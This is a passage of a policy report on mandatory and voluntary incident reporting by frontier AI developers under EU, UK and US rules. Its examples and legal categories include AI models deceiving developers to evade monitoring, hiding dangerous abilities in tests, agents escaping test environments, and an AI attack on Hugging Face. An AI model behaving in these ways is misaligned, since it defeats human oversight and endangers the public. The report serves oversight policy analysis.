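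The Forum plans to try sharing with other frontier developers, but expansion will be difficult. Membership requires a minimum three-year financial commitment and a process for delaying or suspending a model's release, according to a summary by Longterm Wiki. A looser arrangement for outsiders would be easier to join, but members would need to trust them with working jailbreaks. Chinese developers seem unlikely to join soon, because members have used the channel to catch Chinese companies copying their models. A reciprocity rule would also make joining harder for developers with small safety teams.

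An urgent warning to an outsider could include the kinds of request to test but not their exact wording. The warning would be less useful than the full finding, but the recipient would not have to be a member.

### Secrecy and public evidence

Publishing a working jailbreak before other companies have fixed it would be reckless. On Anthropic's scale, a technique that a trusted reporter keeps confidential scores 0 for how easily an attacker could obtain it, while one that is already public gets the maximum. Secrecy also makes companies more willing to share information. The contributor who asked about enforcement thought lawyers and press officers would more readily approve sharing sensitive research with other developers than with the public. The Frontier Model Forum argues that sharing loses its value when participants fear penalties, lawsuits or competitive harm.

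The Fable 5 case lends some support to that fear. A finding that Amazon had first reported privately led to Anthropic's most powerful models going offline for more than two weeks. Some Amazon employees joked that their company had "snitched". The next company to find a flaw in a rival's model may be more cautious about whom it tells, and the rival may be less receptive. But keeping such findings from officials altogether would leave companies to judge the danger of their own products. After the episode, Anthropic promised to notify the government quickly of significant jailbreaks and to let it test the new safeguards.

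None of this explains why the Forum discloses so little about how much members use the channel. The Future of Life Institute found in November 2025 that details of the agreement's implementation and use were "unclear", and the two accounts the Forum has published since only partly clarify them. Members could be exchanging urgent warnings every week or just a few old jailbreaks a year. They also choose what to share, so they might leave out anything embarrassing to themselves even if they use the channel often.

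The Forum could answer many of these questions without helping attackers. It could publish the number of warnings in each category, how many members changed a safeguard as a result, and how long the changes took. With only six members, it would have to avoid details that identify a company, but annual totals would reveal little. OpenAI goes further in its reports on misuse, which name groups of attackers, describe their methods and give the number of accounts it has banned. Those reports are easier to publish because they describe misuse by others and the company's success in stopping it.

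Totals would still depend on the members' honesty, so an independent auditor would have to look for serious flaws that a company had found but never shared. Public events can sometimes prompt part of this search, as when other developers searched their own records after the Hugging Face breach of July 2026. But everyone knew about that breach, and a private channel matters most for problems that are not publicly known.

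Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a new body that might supply such auditors. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) describes a self-regulator modelled on FINRA, which oversees American brokerage firms. It would set standards for reporting safety incidents and testing models before release, and certify outside auditors. The companies first wanted federal oversight, but an executive order failed to win enough support within the Trump administration. They now hope to launch the body without it by early 2027, and have not said what powers the body would have over a company that withholds a report.

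## The European Union's reporting duties

The AI Act requires companies that offer the most capable models in the European Union to report to the AI Office, wherever they are based. They therefore have less choice about what they tell the Office than members of the Frontier Model Forum have about what they tell each other. These reporting duties have applied since 2 August 2025, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026.

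The Act leaves much of the detail to the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio et al., 2025), a voluntary code that independent experts drafted for the Commission. Its safety and security chapter sets out what a company should report and how soon.

### What developers report, and when

| Report | What makes it due | Deadline | Source of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice that a model poses systemic risk | The model meets the legal test, or the company learns that it will | Two weeks | The Act |
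| Safety and Security Model Report | The company places the model on the EU market | By the time of release, or up to 15 business days later in some cases | The Code |
| Serious incident report | The model is involved in a serious incident | "Without undue delay" under the Act; 2 to 15 days under the Code | The Act, with deadlines from the Code |

Systemic risk is the Act's term for large-scale dangers from the most capable models, for example to public health or security. The law presumes that a model poses systemic risk once its training has used more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in President Biden's executive order. A company can argue that its model is an exception. The European Commission explains in its guidance that it can also designate a model below the threshold, because the category includes models that have a significant impact on the European market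 for other reasons.

Companies allocate computing power well before a large training run, so they usually know in advance that a model will cross the threshold. The notice can therefore be due before training ends. In it, the company has to show that the model meets the test. For most models this requires little more than a figure for computing power, from which officials learn almost nothing about what the model can do.

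That information comes in the Model Report. A company that has signed the Code describes how it built the model, what the model can do, which risks it looked for and what safeguards it added. It explains why it considers the remaining risk acceptable and what would change that conclusion. It also attaches any reports from outside evaluators and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, so that officials can judge the results themselves. This is nearly everything that Kolt and colleagues, writing in 2024, wanted governments to receive. The company must revise the report if its argument for safety no longer holds, and must do so at least every six months for its most capable models on the market.

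The Model Report's weakness is its timing. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) describes the report as due before a company places the model on the market, but it can arrive on the day of release. The AI Office might learn early that a large model is coming and then hear nothing about its abilities for months, while the company's staff are already using it. This gap is partly deliberate, because the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research and development before release. A company that kept its best model for internal research might never have to send a Model Report on it.

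### The definition of a serious incident

Article 55, which Prighter's *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56)* reproduces, requires companies to track, document and report "relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures". The report goes to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities.

Article 3 defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to any of these outcomes:

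- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Some of this is very broad. A model that discriminated against job applicants could fall under fundamental rights, and "indirectly" also covers cases in which a person acted on a model's output. But the wording on infrastructure is narrow. If an AI agent cut off a city's electricity and engineers restored it by morning, the company could argue that the disruption was not irreversible. It would then have to report only if the blackout seriously harmed people, property or the environment, or breached fundamental rights.

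The definition excludes near misses, since all four outcomes require actual harm or a breach of the law. If an agent escaped from a test environment and did no damage, the escape would not be a serious incident under the Act, though it would be a control incident under the American guidance of October 2026. The definition also fits frontier developers awkwardly, because it refers to AI systems, meaning products built around a model, while Article 55 puts the duty on the company that provides the model.

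The Code only partly helps with this. The law firm Latham & Watkins points out that the drafters left the criteria for reporting serious incidents open, which gives companies some leeway. Two companies could read "serious harm to property" differently and both believe they had complied.

### The Code's deadlines

The Code replaces "without undue delay" with a number of days for each type of harm.

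| What happened | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach related to the model, including the theft or escape of its weights | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights obligations | 15 days |

A company has twice as long to report a death as a cybersecurity breach, probably because a breach can spread in the meantime and officials may still be able to limit it. Cybersecurity breaches are the most important addition to the Act's list, because a company that has signed the Code may have to report an AI agent's break-in even if nobody can show that it caused serious harm.

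The time limit runs from when the company becomes aware that its model was involved. The company doesn't need proof, at least for critical infrastructure, where ALLAI notes that a reasonable suspicion is enough. NHTSA's crash order is stricter, because its time limit runs from an allegation. Under the European rule, a company that monitors its models poorly becomes aware later and so can report later. The Code partly makes up for this by requiring companies to look for incidents. According to the Future of Life Institute, they must follow media reports, research papers and incident databases, and give users and other companies a clear way to report problems.

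The first report covers when the incident happened, what harm it did and to whom, how events unfolded, and how the model was involved. It also covers what the company has done and what it thinks the authorities should do. The company can submit its root-cause analysis later. It updates the report at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved and sends a final version within 60 days after that. This sequence addresses the Frontier Model Forum's objection to hasty deadlines. If the same rules had applied in the Australian case, they would have prohibited OpenAI's month of silence.

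The Code mentions near misses only as supporting evidence in a report on a serious incident. The company should include any related pattern it noticed while monitoring the model, such as data on near misses, so officials would learn about these warning signs only after the incident.

### What the law requires and what signatories promise

Companies do not have to sign the Code. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that they may use other suitable methods to show that they comply with the Act. Following the Code is also not conclusive evidence of compliance, according to the text that the institute reproduces.

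The Act itself requires the notice within two weeks, an assessment of the model's risks, and incident reports without undue delay. The full Model Report, the number of days for each type of incident, the four-weekly updates and the separate category for cybersecurity breaches are promises by signatories. A signatory that agreed to report a breach within five days and took eight would have broken its promise, but the Commission could not fine it without showing that it had violated the Act. The promise would be useful evidence, because the company would struggle to argue that it had reported without undue delay.

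Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral were among the companies that had signed the whole Code by August 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused, on the grounds that the Code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. No major Chinese developer was on the Commission's first list. (The more than 180 organisations mentioned in Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) signed a different code, on labelling AI-generated content.)

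The safety chapter concerns only a small number of companies, as the European Commission notes, so each refusal to sign matters. Meta remains bound by Article 55, but it has not accepted the five-day deadline or agreed to send a Model Report. The Commission has indicated that companies outside the Code may receive more requests for information, which gives them some reason to sign. It can also consider a company's commitments under the Code when setting a fine.

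### What the AI Office can do with a report

A report can lead to increasingly strong measures. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, lists the relevant parts of the Act: Article 91 on information, Article 92 on evaluation, Article 93 on corrective measures and Article 101 on fines.

The AI Office can first ask for the documents a company must keep and for any other information it needs to judge compliance. If the answers are insufficient, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risk, especially after a warning from the Commission's scientific panel of outside experts. For either kind of evaluation, it can demand access to the model, including its source code.

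If an evaluation raises a serious and well-founded concern, the Commission can require the company to reduce the risk. It can also restrict the model's availability in the EU, or order the company to withdraw or recall it. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. Companies can be liable for giving incomplete or misleading answers as well as for breaking the underlying rules. Liability for such answers is a stronger check on honesty than anything in the Frontier Model Forum's agreement.

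A recall in Europe would not stop a company from training a model in California or using it there, and it would do little about downloaded copies of an open-weight model. The process is also likely to be slow. The Commission has to follow procedures that protect the company's right to be heard, so it could hardly match the 90 minutes that the US government gave Anthropic in June 2026. The delay may help companies with a sound defence, but it would be a serious problem if a dangerous model were already in use.

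The Act sets no deadline for the AI Office to respond to an incident report from a frontier developer, so a developer could meet every deadline in the Code and receive no answer. The Act does set a deadline for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. When a company reports a serious incident involving one of these systems, the national authority must take appropriate measures within seven days.

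An amending law known as the AI Omnibus postponed the Act's rules for certain high-risk systems until December 2027, and for those built into regulated products until August 2028, Xinhua reported. The Commission's powers over general-purpose models still took effect on schedule. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

The AI Office made its first known use of the powers on 24 August 2026, when it sent formal requests for information to providers of general-purpose models. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions about their duties under Article 55. Mätzler, whose firm represents such providers, describes the Office's approach before August as very cooperative. The new requests suggest that it now expects companies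 to have their documents ready.

The Office has since begun its investigation into OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach. No fine, recall or restriction of a frontier model under these powers has become public.

### Confidentiality and other developers

Article 78 requires the Commission and national authorities to protect trade secrets, source code and other confidential information that companies give them. Officials may ask only for what they strictly need, and they must keep it secure. This makes it less risky for a developer to report candidly to them than to publish the same information. However, the AI Office can still use a report as evidence against the company that sent it.

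Despite the duty of confidentiality, the same article allows the authorities to exchange information and warn others of a danger. If OpenAI reported a flaw that probably affected Google's models too, the AI Office could warn Google without revealing how OpenAI had built its model. But the Act does not routinely require such warnings. Nor does it require the Office to compare incidents across companies, send the lessons to other developers or publish anonymised accounts of incidents the way NASA does for aviation.

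This wastes some of the system's main advantage. The AI Office receives reports from every major developer in the European market, including those outside the Frontier Model Forum, so it is unusually well placed to notice when several models fail in the same way.

Under the Code, signatories publish summaries of their Model Reports where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they can remove sensitive details. Each company judges what is necessary, and the summaries cover individual models, so they can't replace an account of what went wrong across the industry.

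### Staff and expertise

The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when the powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The AI Office as a whole had more than 125 staff in 2025, but many of them work on research funding, industrial policy and other matters.

The unit's 36 staff could probably cope with incident reports alone, since they number more than twice what O'Brien and colleagues proposed for their early-warning office. But they also have to assess long Model Reports, test new models and check companies' claims about their safeguards. One difficult investigation could occupy a large part of the team, and a fault shared by several developers would lead to several investigations at once.

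The Office can get outside help from the scientific panel, which has up to 60 members, and from a lead scientific adviser it has appointed to support testing, as Mätzler reports. He thinks the first requests show that the Office has "done its homework". That is encouraging, but writing good questions takes less technical skill than finding out whether a model has hidden a dangerous ability during a test.

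It has also opened other channels for information. The public can file complaints, companies that build on general-purpose models can report suspected violations, and people who work with AI developers can use a confidential whistleblower tool. These channels could reveal incidents that a developer failed to report. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face breach from a company blog post. He urged the Office to use its powers more actively, according to 高.

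National authorities are further behind. By March 2026, only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission about the single contact point each was supposed to set up by August 2025. A developer with an incident to report might have had trouble finding the right national authority.

### The United Kingdom's voluntary arrangement

In Britain, by contrast, the AI Security Institute (AISI), founded in 2023, has an international reputation for testing frontier models but is not a regulator. Companies cooperate with it voluntarily, and no British law on frontier AI requires them to report incidents.

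In November 2026, a parliamentary committee recommended changing this. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) identifies ten gaps in Britain's framework for AI safety and makes recommendations on each, including mandatory incident reporting and a power to restrict or halt a model's deployment. The committee also wants legal powers to access models, independent checks on companies' safety claims, controls on internal use and better protection for whistleblowers.

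The committee found that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that developers will give access to new models before release, disclose incidents, or act when AISI's assessment of a model differs from their own. The last weakness is probably the most serious, since AISI could correctly identify a danger and explain it to the developer, and the developer could still release the model. Mandatory reporting would not solve that problem without a power to block releases.

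Access can also come with conditions. In *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), the committee's chair, Liam Byrne, published an exchange in which he told the Prime Minister that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an evaluator's published evidence. The Prime Minister answered that some people in the industry had said intervention was needed.

Mandatory reporting was already being proposed in 2024, when the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, called its absence a concerning gap, citing more than 10,000 safety incidents that news outlets had recorded since 2014. After the Hugging Face breach, the chair of the Commons science committee, Chi Onwurah, asked the AI minister what reporting requirements existed and whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient. Her letter, the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), requested a reply by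 18 September. In a letter to Byrne's committee on 23 September, the minister, Kanishka Narayan, said only that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration" (Narayan, 2026).

The government has since moved closer to the committee's view. On 30 November the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, called for international agreement on four principles, including that developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly, and that independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) adds that Britain will seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI during its G20 presidency in 2027. For now, Burnham has asked companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with testing, but he did not commit the government to a domestic law on incident reporting or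 a power to stop a release.

There is a reasonable case for starting with an international compact, because most of the leading models come from American and Chinese companies, which the committee acknowledges are outside Britain's jurisdiction. But a compact might take years to produce binding duties. The EU faces the same difficulty with foreign companies and has made reporting a condition of access to its market. Britain could do the same, although its smaller market gives it less leverage.

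The government plans to require some reports through its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would give data centres, managed IT companies and providers of essential services 24 hours to report serious cyberattacks. The duty would fall on the organisations that run those services, so a hospital would have to report an attack by an AI agent but the agent's developer would not. The government normally has two months to answer a committee's report, so its reply on mandatory reporting is due in January 2027.

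## Reporting laws in the United States

The United States had a national reporting rule for frontier developers before the European Union did, but it lasted less than 15 months. California has since passed its own law, followed by New York and Illinois, and a bill in Congress would replace the reporting rules in all three states.

### The federal rule that ended in 2025

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, directed the Commerce Department to require reports from any company training, or planning to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. The threshold was a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological data such as genetic sequences. Companies had to report their training plans, who held the model's weights and how the weights were protected. They also had to submit red-team results on dangerous capabilities, such as helping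 with biological weapons, finding software flaws and copying itself.

The order required companies to report only on plans and capabilities, not incidents, which makes it almost the reverse of the state laws that came later.

The department surveyed companies in early 2024 but never published their answers. In September 2024 it proposed a rule that would have required companies to tell it each quarter about any training run above the threshold that they planned for the next six months. Companies would then have had 30 days to answer the department's questions.

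President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term, before the department had finished the rule. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government collect information from industries important to national defence. Congress had never voted on AI reporting, so a new president could end the requirement without its approval.

Most importantly, the government lost advance notice of training runs. California's law, SB 53, does not require companies to tell anyone before they train a larger model, and neither would the FRONTIER Act, the bill in Congress. The federal government has also tried to stop the states from filling this gap. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says the federal government has "actively opposed" state regulation of frontier AI because it fears slowing the technology down.

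### What California counts as an incident

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations, counting any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue count as "large" and have extra duties. Every frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident", which is any of the following:

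- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm.
- The loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury.
- A model uses deception against its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to bring it out does not count.

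A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. A fall in a company's share price does not count as damage.

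These thresholds are high. If a foreign spy copied the weights of the world's best model and nobody was hurt, the developer would not have to tell California, though a company that has signed the EU's Code of Practice would have to report the same theft. Nor would a developer have to tell California about an AI agent that shut down a port's computers and cost its operator $300 million, unless the incident injured someone or involved deceiving the developer.

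Deception is the only category that does not require harm, so it is the most useful for early warning. But the developer itself must decide whether a model that misled its monitors made a catastrophe materially more likely, and a company that would prefer not to report can usually find an argument that the deception did not.

Transformer's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI* objects that companies don't have to give the state specifics about a risk until after harm has occurred, which leaves employees to raise the alarm. This slightly overstates the problem because the deception category is an exception, but it is a fair description of the other three categories.

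The law protects employees who manage these risks if they tell the state attorney general or a federal authority about a specific and substantial danger. The whistleblower provisions define an incident more broadly than the reporting rules do. Their definition includes thefts of model weights that lead only to property damage, and it covers general-purpose models of any size. An employee's job can therefore include managing incidents that the company has no duty to report.

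*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, calls it a mistake that the law did not cover OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face.

### What happens to a report in California

Reports go to the Office of Emergency Services, which coordinates the state's response to disasters such as wildfires and earthquakes. A developer must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. That notice does not have to go to the Office of Emergency Services, so the office could learn of the most dangerous incidents two weeks after another authority does.

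The report can be short. It must give the date of the incident, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether internal use of a model was involved. The developer does not have to explain the cause or say what it has done to prevent a repeat. It may send an amended report if it learns more, whereas the EU's Code requires regular updates.

The office must review the reports that developers send and may review those from the public. California's law gives it no power to demand documents, inspect a model or order a change. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, by suing large developers for up to $1 million per violation. Frontier developers with less revenue have the same duty to report, but the law sets no penalty if they fail to do so.

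The office or the attorney general may share an incident report with the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or an appropriate state agency, after weighing risks to trade secrets and security. The law does not list other developers as recipients, so if a report described a flaw they probably shared, the office would have no express authority to warn them.

Large developers must also send the office a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. These summaries are due every three months or on another "reasonable schedule" that the developer sets. They are the closest thing to an early warning in the law because they can cover models the public has never used. But the developer writes both the assessment and the summary, and the office cannot require it to share the underlying tests. Only staff who need the information may read the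 summaries, which are not on the law's list of reports that officials may forward.

California's public records law does not apply to the incident reports, the summaries or the reports from employees. Starting in January 2027, the office will instead send the Legislature and the Governor an annual report with anonymised totals. The first report may cover few incidents if an attack like the one on Hugging Face does not qualify as reportable.

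One provision lets California accept federal reporting in place of its own. The office can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose standards for incident reporting are at least as strict as the state's. A developer may then follow that document instead, even if California never receives a report. A developer that chooses this route but doesn't meet the federal standard violates state law. In principle, California could use this provision to make voluntary federal guidance, such as the practices that three agencies published in October 2026, binding on companies that opted into it. The guidance would have to be strict enough to qualify.

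### Carrying out the Californian law

In November 2026, the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, published *Trust but Verify*, a study of how to implement SB 53 (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026). The study describes the law as a bargain. Companies have most of the expertise, so the state trusts them to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and public bodies then check their claims. The evidence should help lawmakers write better rules later.

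More than a year after the law passed, the study still treats some basic matters as choices for California to make, including which companies the rules should cover, how detailed a company's safety framework should be, and how officials should sort information about incidents. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues also conclude that the state will need to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents and to strengthen the organisations that evaluate models.

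So far, SB 53 relies more on trust than on verification. It requires a large developer to publish its approach to using outside assessors, but not to hire any. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, predicts that without outside verification the state will enforce the law only in fairly egregious cases, and adds that a company could lawfully publish a framework that amounts to doing almost nothing. That example is extreme, but the law does hold companies mainly to promises they write themselves.

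The study's list of contributors shows how few specialists there are. One contributor has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, which should help the office understand the reports it gets. Another has joined Anthropic, and one of the study's advisers now works at OpenAI.

California is considering stronger rules. On 18 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom told state agencies to speed up work on two new audit laws and to recommend further measures by 16 November. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) lists the subjects of those recommendations as expanded incident reporting, mandatory independent verification, auditors based inside the companies, and kill switches for models. One of the audit laws creates a class of state-approved auditors that developers may choose to hire, and the other requires AI auditors to register from 2029. Neither law requires developers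 to undergo an audit.

Legislation will probably take a while. Moses points out that a California bill normally takes effect the January after it passes, and that lawmakers need a two-thirds vote to bring it into force sooner. An ordinary bill passed in 2027 would therefore apply from 2028.

### New York's shorter deadline

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026, after amendments that brought it closer to California's law. Both laws use a threshold of 10^26 operations. A client alert from the law firm Wiley, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), identifies the main difference as the reporting deadline, which is 72 hours in New York and 15 days in California.

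The reports go to a new office within the Department of Financial Services, the state's regulator of banks and insurers. Since 2017 the department has required those companies to report serious cyberattacks within 72 hours, so it has relevant experience with confidential reports that arrive before anyone fully understands the event.

However, a report to New York has to contain only the same four items as a report to California, according to IRMI, which publishes guidance on insurance and risk. The shorter deadline therefore gives officials the same limited information 12 days earlier. The new office's power to make rules may matter more, because it lets New York fill in details without waiting for the legislature.

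New York's attorney general enforces the RAISE Act, and private citizens cannot sue under it. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to eWEEK's *NY Governor Seeks AI Safety Via RAISE Act Signing*. These sums are small for a frontier developer and far below the maximum fines under the EU's AI Act.

In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) worry that the law gives some organisations a reason not to report at all. They want New York to make reports cheaper to file and set strong standards for disclosing conflicts of interest.

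### Illinois's audits

Illinois strengthened the Californian model in a different way, by adding an annual audit. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, and the law takes effect at the start of 2027. It too requires incident reports, and from 2028 an independent third party must also check each year whether a large developer has followed its own safety framework.

A yearly audit is useful for reporting because it gives an outsider a reason to look through the company's records and may turn up something the company should have reported. It is far too slow to warn anyone of an incident. It also has the same limit that ARI identified in California, since an auditor can confirm that a company kept its promises even if the promises were weak.

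New York's legislature passed a similar requirement, but the final law omitted it after months of negotiation strongly influenced by industry, according to NYU Stern's *Show Your Work* (2026). Technology companies also lobbied hard against the Illinois bill, although Anthropic and OpenAI did not join them.

The law firm Akerman compares SB 315 to securities law, which makes companies disclose their risks and leaves investors to decide what to do. On that reading, Illinois can punish a company for failing to disclose something, but officials cannot decide that a model is too dangerous to release, and even an alarming report would give them no new power over the model.

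*The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (LaRoche, 2026) observes that the laws in all three states require developers to report incidents but do not specify what investigation follows or what evidence the developer must keep. For example, California's SB 53 requires a developer that redacts part of a published safety document to keep the redacted text for five years, but it has no such rule for the computer logs that would show what an AI agent did. A company could therefore delete those logs before an official asked for them without violating SB 53.

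### The FRONTIER Act

In June 2026 a bipartisan group in the House of Representatives released a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed it within hours, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). On 23 July two of the draft's backers, Republican Jay Obernolte of California and Democrat Lori Trahan of Massachusetts, introduced a revised version of the part on frontier models, with four cosponsors from both parties.

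The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, borrows much of its language from SB 53 but changes it in important ways.

| | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of a model's weights | Reportable if it results in death or injury | Always reportable |
| Loss of control of a model | Reportable if it causes death or injury | Always reportable |
| Ordinary deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer has facts that support a reasonable belief |
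| Recipient | California's Office of Emergency Services | A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, and state attorneys general who opt in |
| Summaries of risk from internal use | Every three months, or on a schedule the developer sets | Every three months, or on a schedule the Under Secretary accepts |
| Maximum penalty for not reporting | $1 million per violation, for large developers | $1 million per violation for each day, for any frontier developer |
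| Power to stop a model | None | The Commerce Secretary, if a catastrophic risk is imminent |

Removing the requirement for death or injury makes the law cover many near misses as well as disasters. The daily penalty strengthens the law, since a company that hid an incident for 30 days past the deadline could owe $30 million.

However, the bill does not define "loss of control". In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, cosponsor Erin Houchin mentions a model that had just broken out of its developer's testing environment and says that incidents like this should not stay hidden. Most people would call that a loss of control, but a developer whose staff shut the model down within minutes might argue that they never lost control, a dispute that a one-line definition would prevent.

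The FRONTIER Act also goes further than the state laws on what happens after a report. The Under Secretary must review every report from a developer. After an incident, the Under Secretary can order an extra assessment by a licensed independent organisation if the developer is "very large", with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending on AI development over three years. These organisations would also assess very large developers at least every six months.

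After a routine assessment, the company has 14 days to describe how it will fix the problems. The assessor then has seven days to judge whether the fixes are adequate, and the company must report to the Under Secretary within 30 days of receiving the original findings. Most reporting schemes lack such detailed follow-up, although the timetable binds only the company and the assessor, not the government.

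In an emergency, the Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use. The order would take effect as soon as the developer received it and would have to state the conditions for lifting it. If an assessor concludes that a very large developer's model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the Secretary within 72 hours.

An incident can be serious enough to report but fall far short of an emergency, which leaves the government few ways to make the developer fix the problem. Suppose an AI agent at a medium-sized developer escapes and breaks into several companies without doing much damage. The developer would have to report it within 72 hours. But the Under Secretary could not order an assessment, because the developer is too small, and the Secretary could not intervene unless there was an imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious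 injuries, or of $1 billion in damage.

The bill's reporting section also does not provide for warnings to other developers. Only federal staff who need the information and state attorneys general who opt in would see the reports. Congress and the President would get anonymised totals each year from 2028. The bill lacks the whistleblower protections in SB 53. This omission is strange because the bill invites members of the public to report incidents in confidence, and employees are the most likely to know of them.

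The bill would set a national standard for transparency, auditing and catastrophic-risk reporting. It would override the laws in California, New York and Illinois in those areas.

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) was still pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September (LegiScan, 2026, *FRONTIER Act*). Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 must be reintroduced.

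### Which developers should report

SB 53, the RAISE Act and the FRONTIER Act all use 10^26 computing operations as their basic threshold. This threshold is practical because a developer can work out whether the law will apply before it starts training, and an outsider can check the answer more easily than a claim about what a model can do. California's lawmakers told the state's Department of Technology to consider both advantages when it recommends changes to the law's definitions each year.

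A high threshold also spares small companies. Scott Franklin, a Republican cosponsor of the FRONTIER Act, supports the bill partly because it focuses on the few companies that build the most powerful models and leaves start-ups alone.

The main objection is that computing power is becoming a worse guide to danger. According to Carnegie Endowment (2025), critics of SB 1047, an earlier California bill that Newsom vetoed, argued that a fixed threshold would become obsolete. It could cover routine work while missing smaller models that had gained worrying abilities through more efficient training. Missing those models seems the more serious problem, since a company that reports unnecessarily wastes some time, while one below the threshold may never report.

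Matias and Zhang think a threshold based on computing power doesn't work for AI agents, whose risk depends on how independently they act, which tools they have and where people use them. They cite researchers at the University of Toronto who showed in June 2026 that publicly available models, running on local computers, could power a worm that changes its strategy as it spreads between devices. The developer of an open model may never see what people do with it, so Matias and Zhang want incident reporting to cover the whole chain of companies that deploy a model. This would catch more incidents, but thousands of companies would have to report, and an office with a few staff would struggle to read their reports.

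The FRONTIER Act handles gains in algorithmic efficiency particularly badly. The Under Secretary would have to consider advances in algorithms when reviewing the computing power threshold, but could only raise it. Better algorithms mean that a dangerous model needs less computing power, so it would often make more sense to lower the threshold. SB 53 is a little more flexible because the Department of Technology can recommend a change in either direction, though only the Legislature can make it.

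Revenue thresholds can miss well-funded developers. Under SB 53, a developer with billions of dollars from investors but almost no sales is not "large", so it avoids the quarterly summaries and the penalties. The FRONTIER Act partly fixes this by applying its basic reporting duties and penalties at any level of revenue. But it counts a developer as large only if it has both $50 million in revenue over three years and $1 billion in spending on AI, so a company with no revenue would still avoid the extra duties.

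### One federal recipient or several states

Supporters of the FRONTIER Act mostly argue for simplicity. Trahan wants a "single, clear national standard", and another cosponsor, Scott Peters, contrasts the bill with a "fifty-state patchwork". From January 2027, a developer that has a serious incident may have to meet New York's 72-hour deadline and California's 15-day deadline, report to Illinois as well, and decide separately whether the incident qualifies in each state. The developer would be doing this legal work while still trying to contain the incident.

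A better argument for a federal recipient is that it would receive every developer's reports and could compare them and act on them. The Commerce Secretary could restrict a flawed model throughout the United States, whereas California's emergency office can do little about a flaw in a model that people use all over the country.

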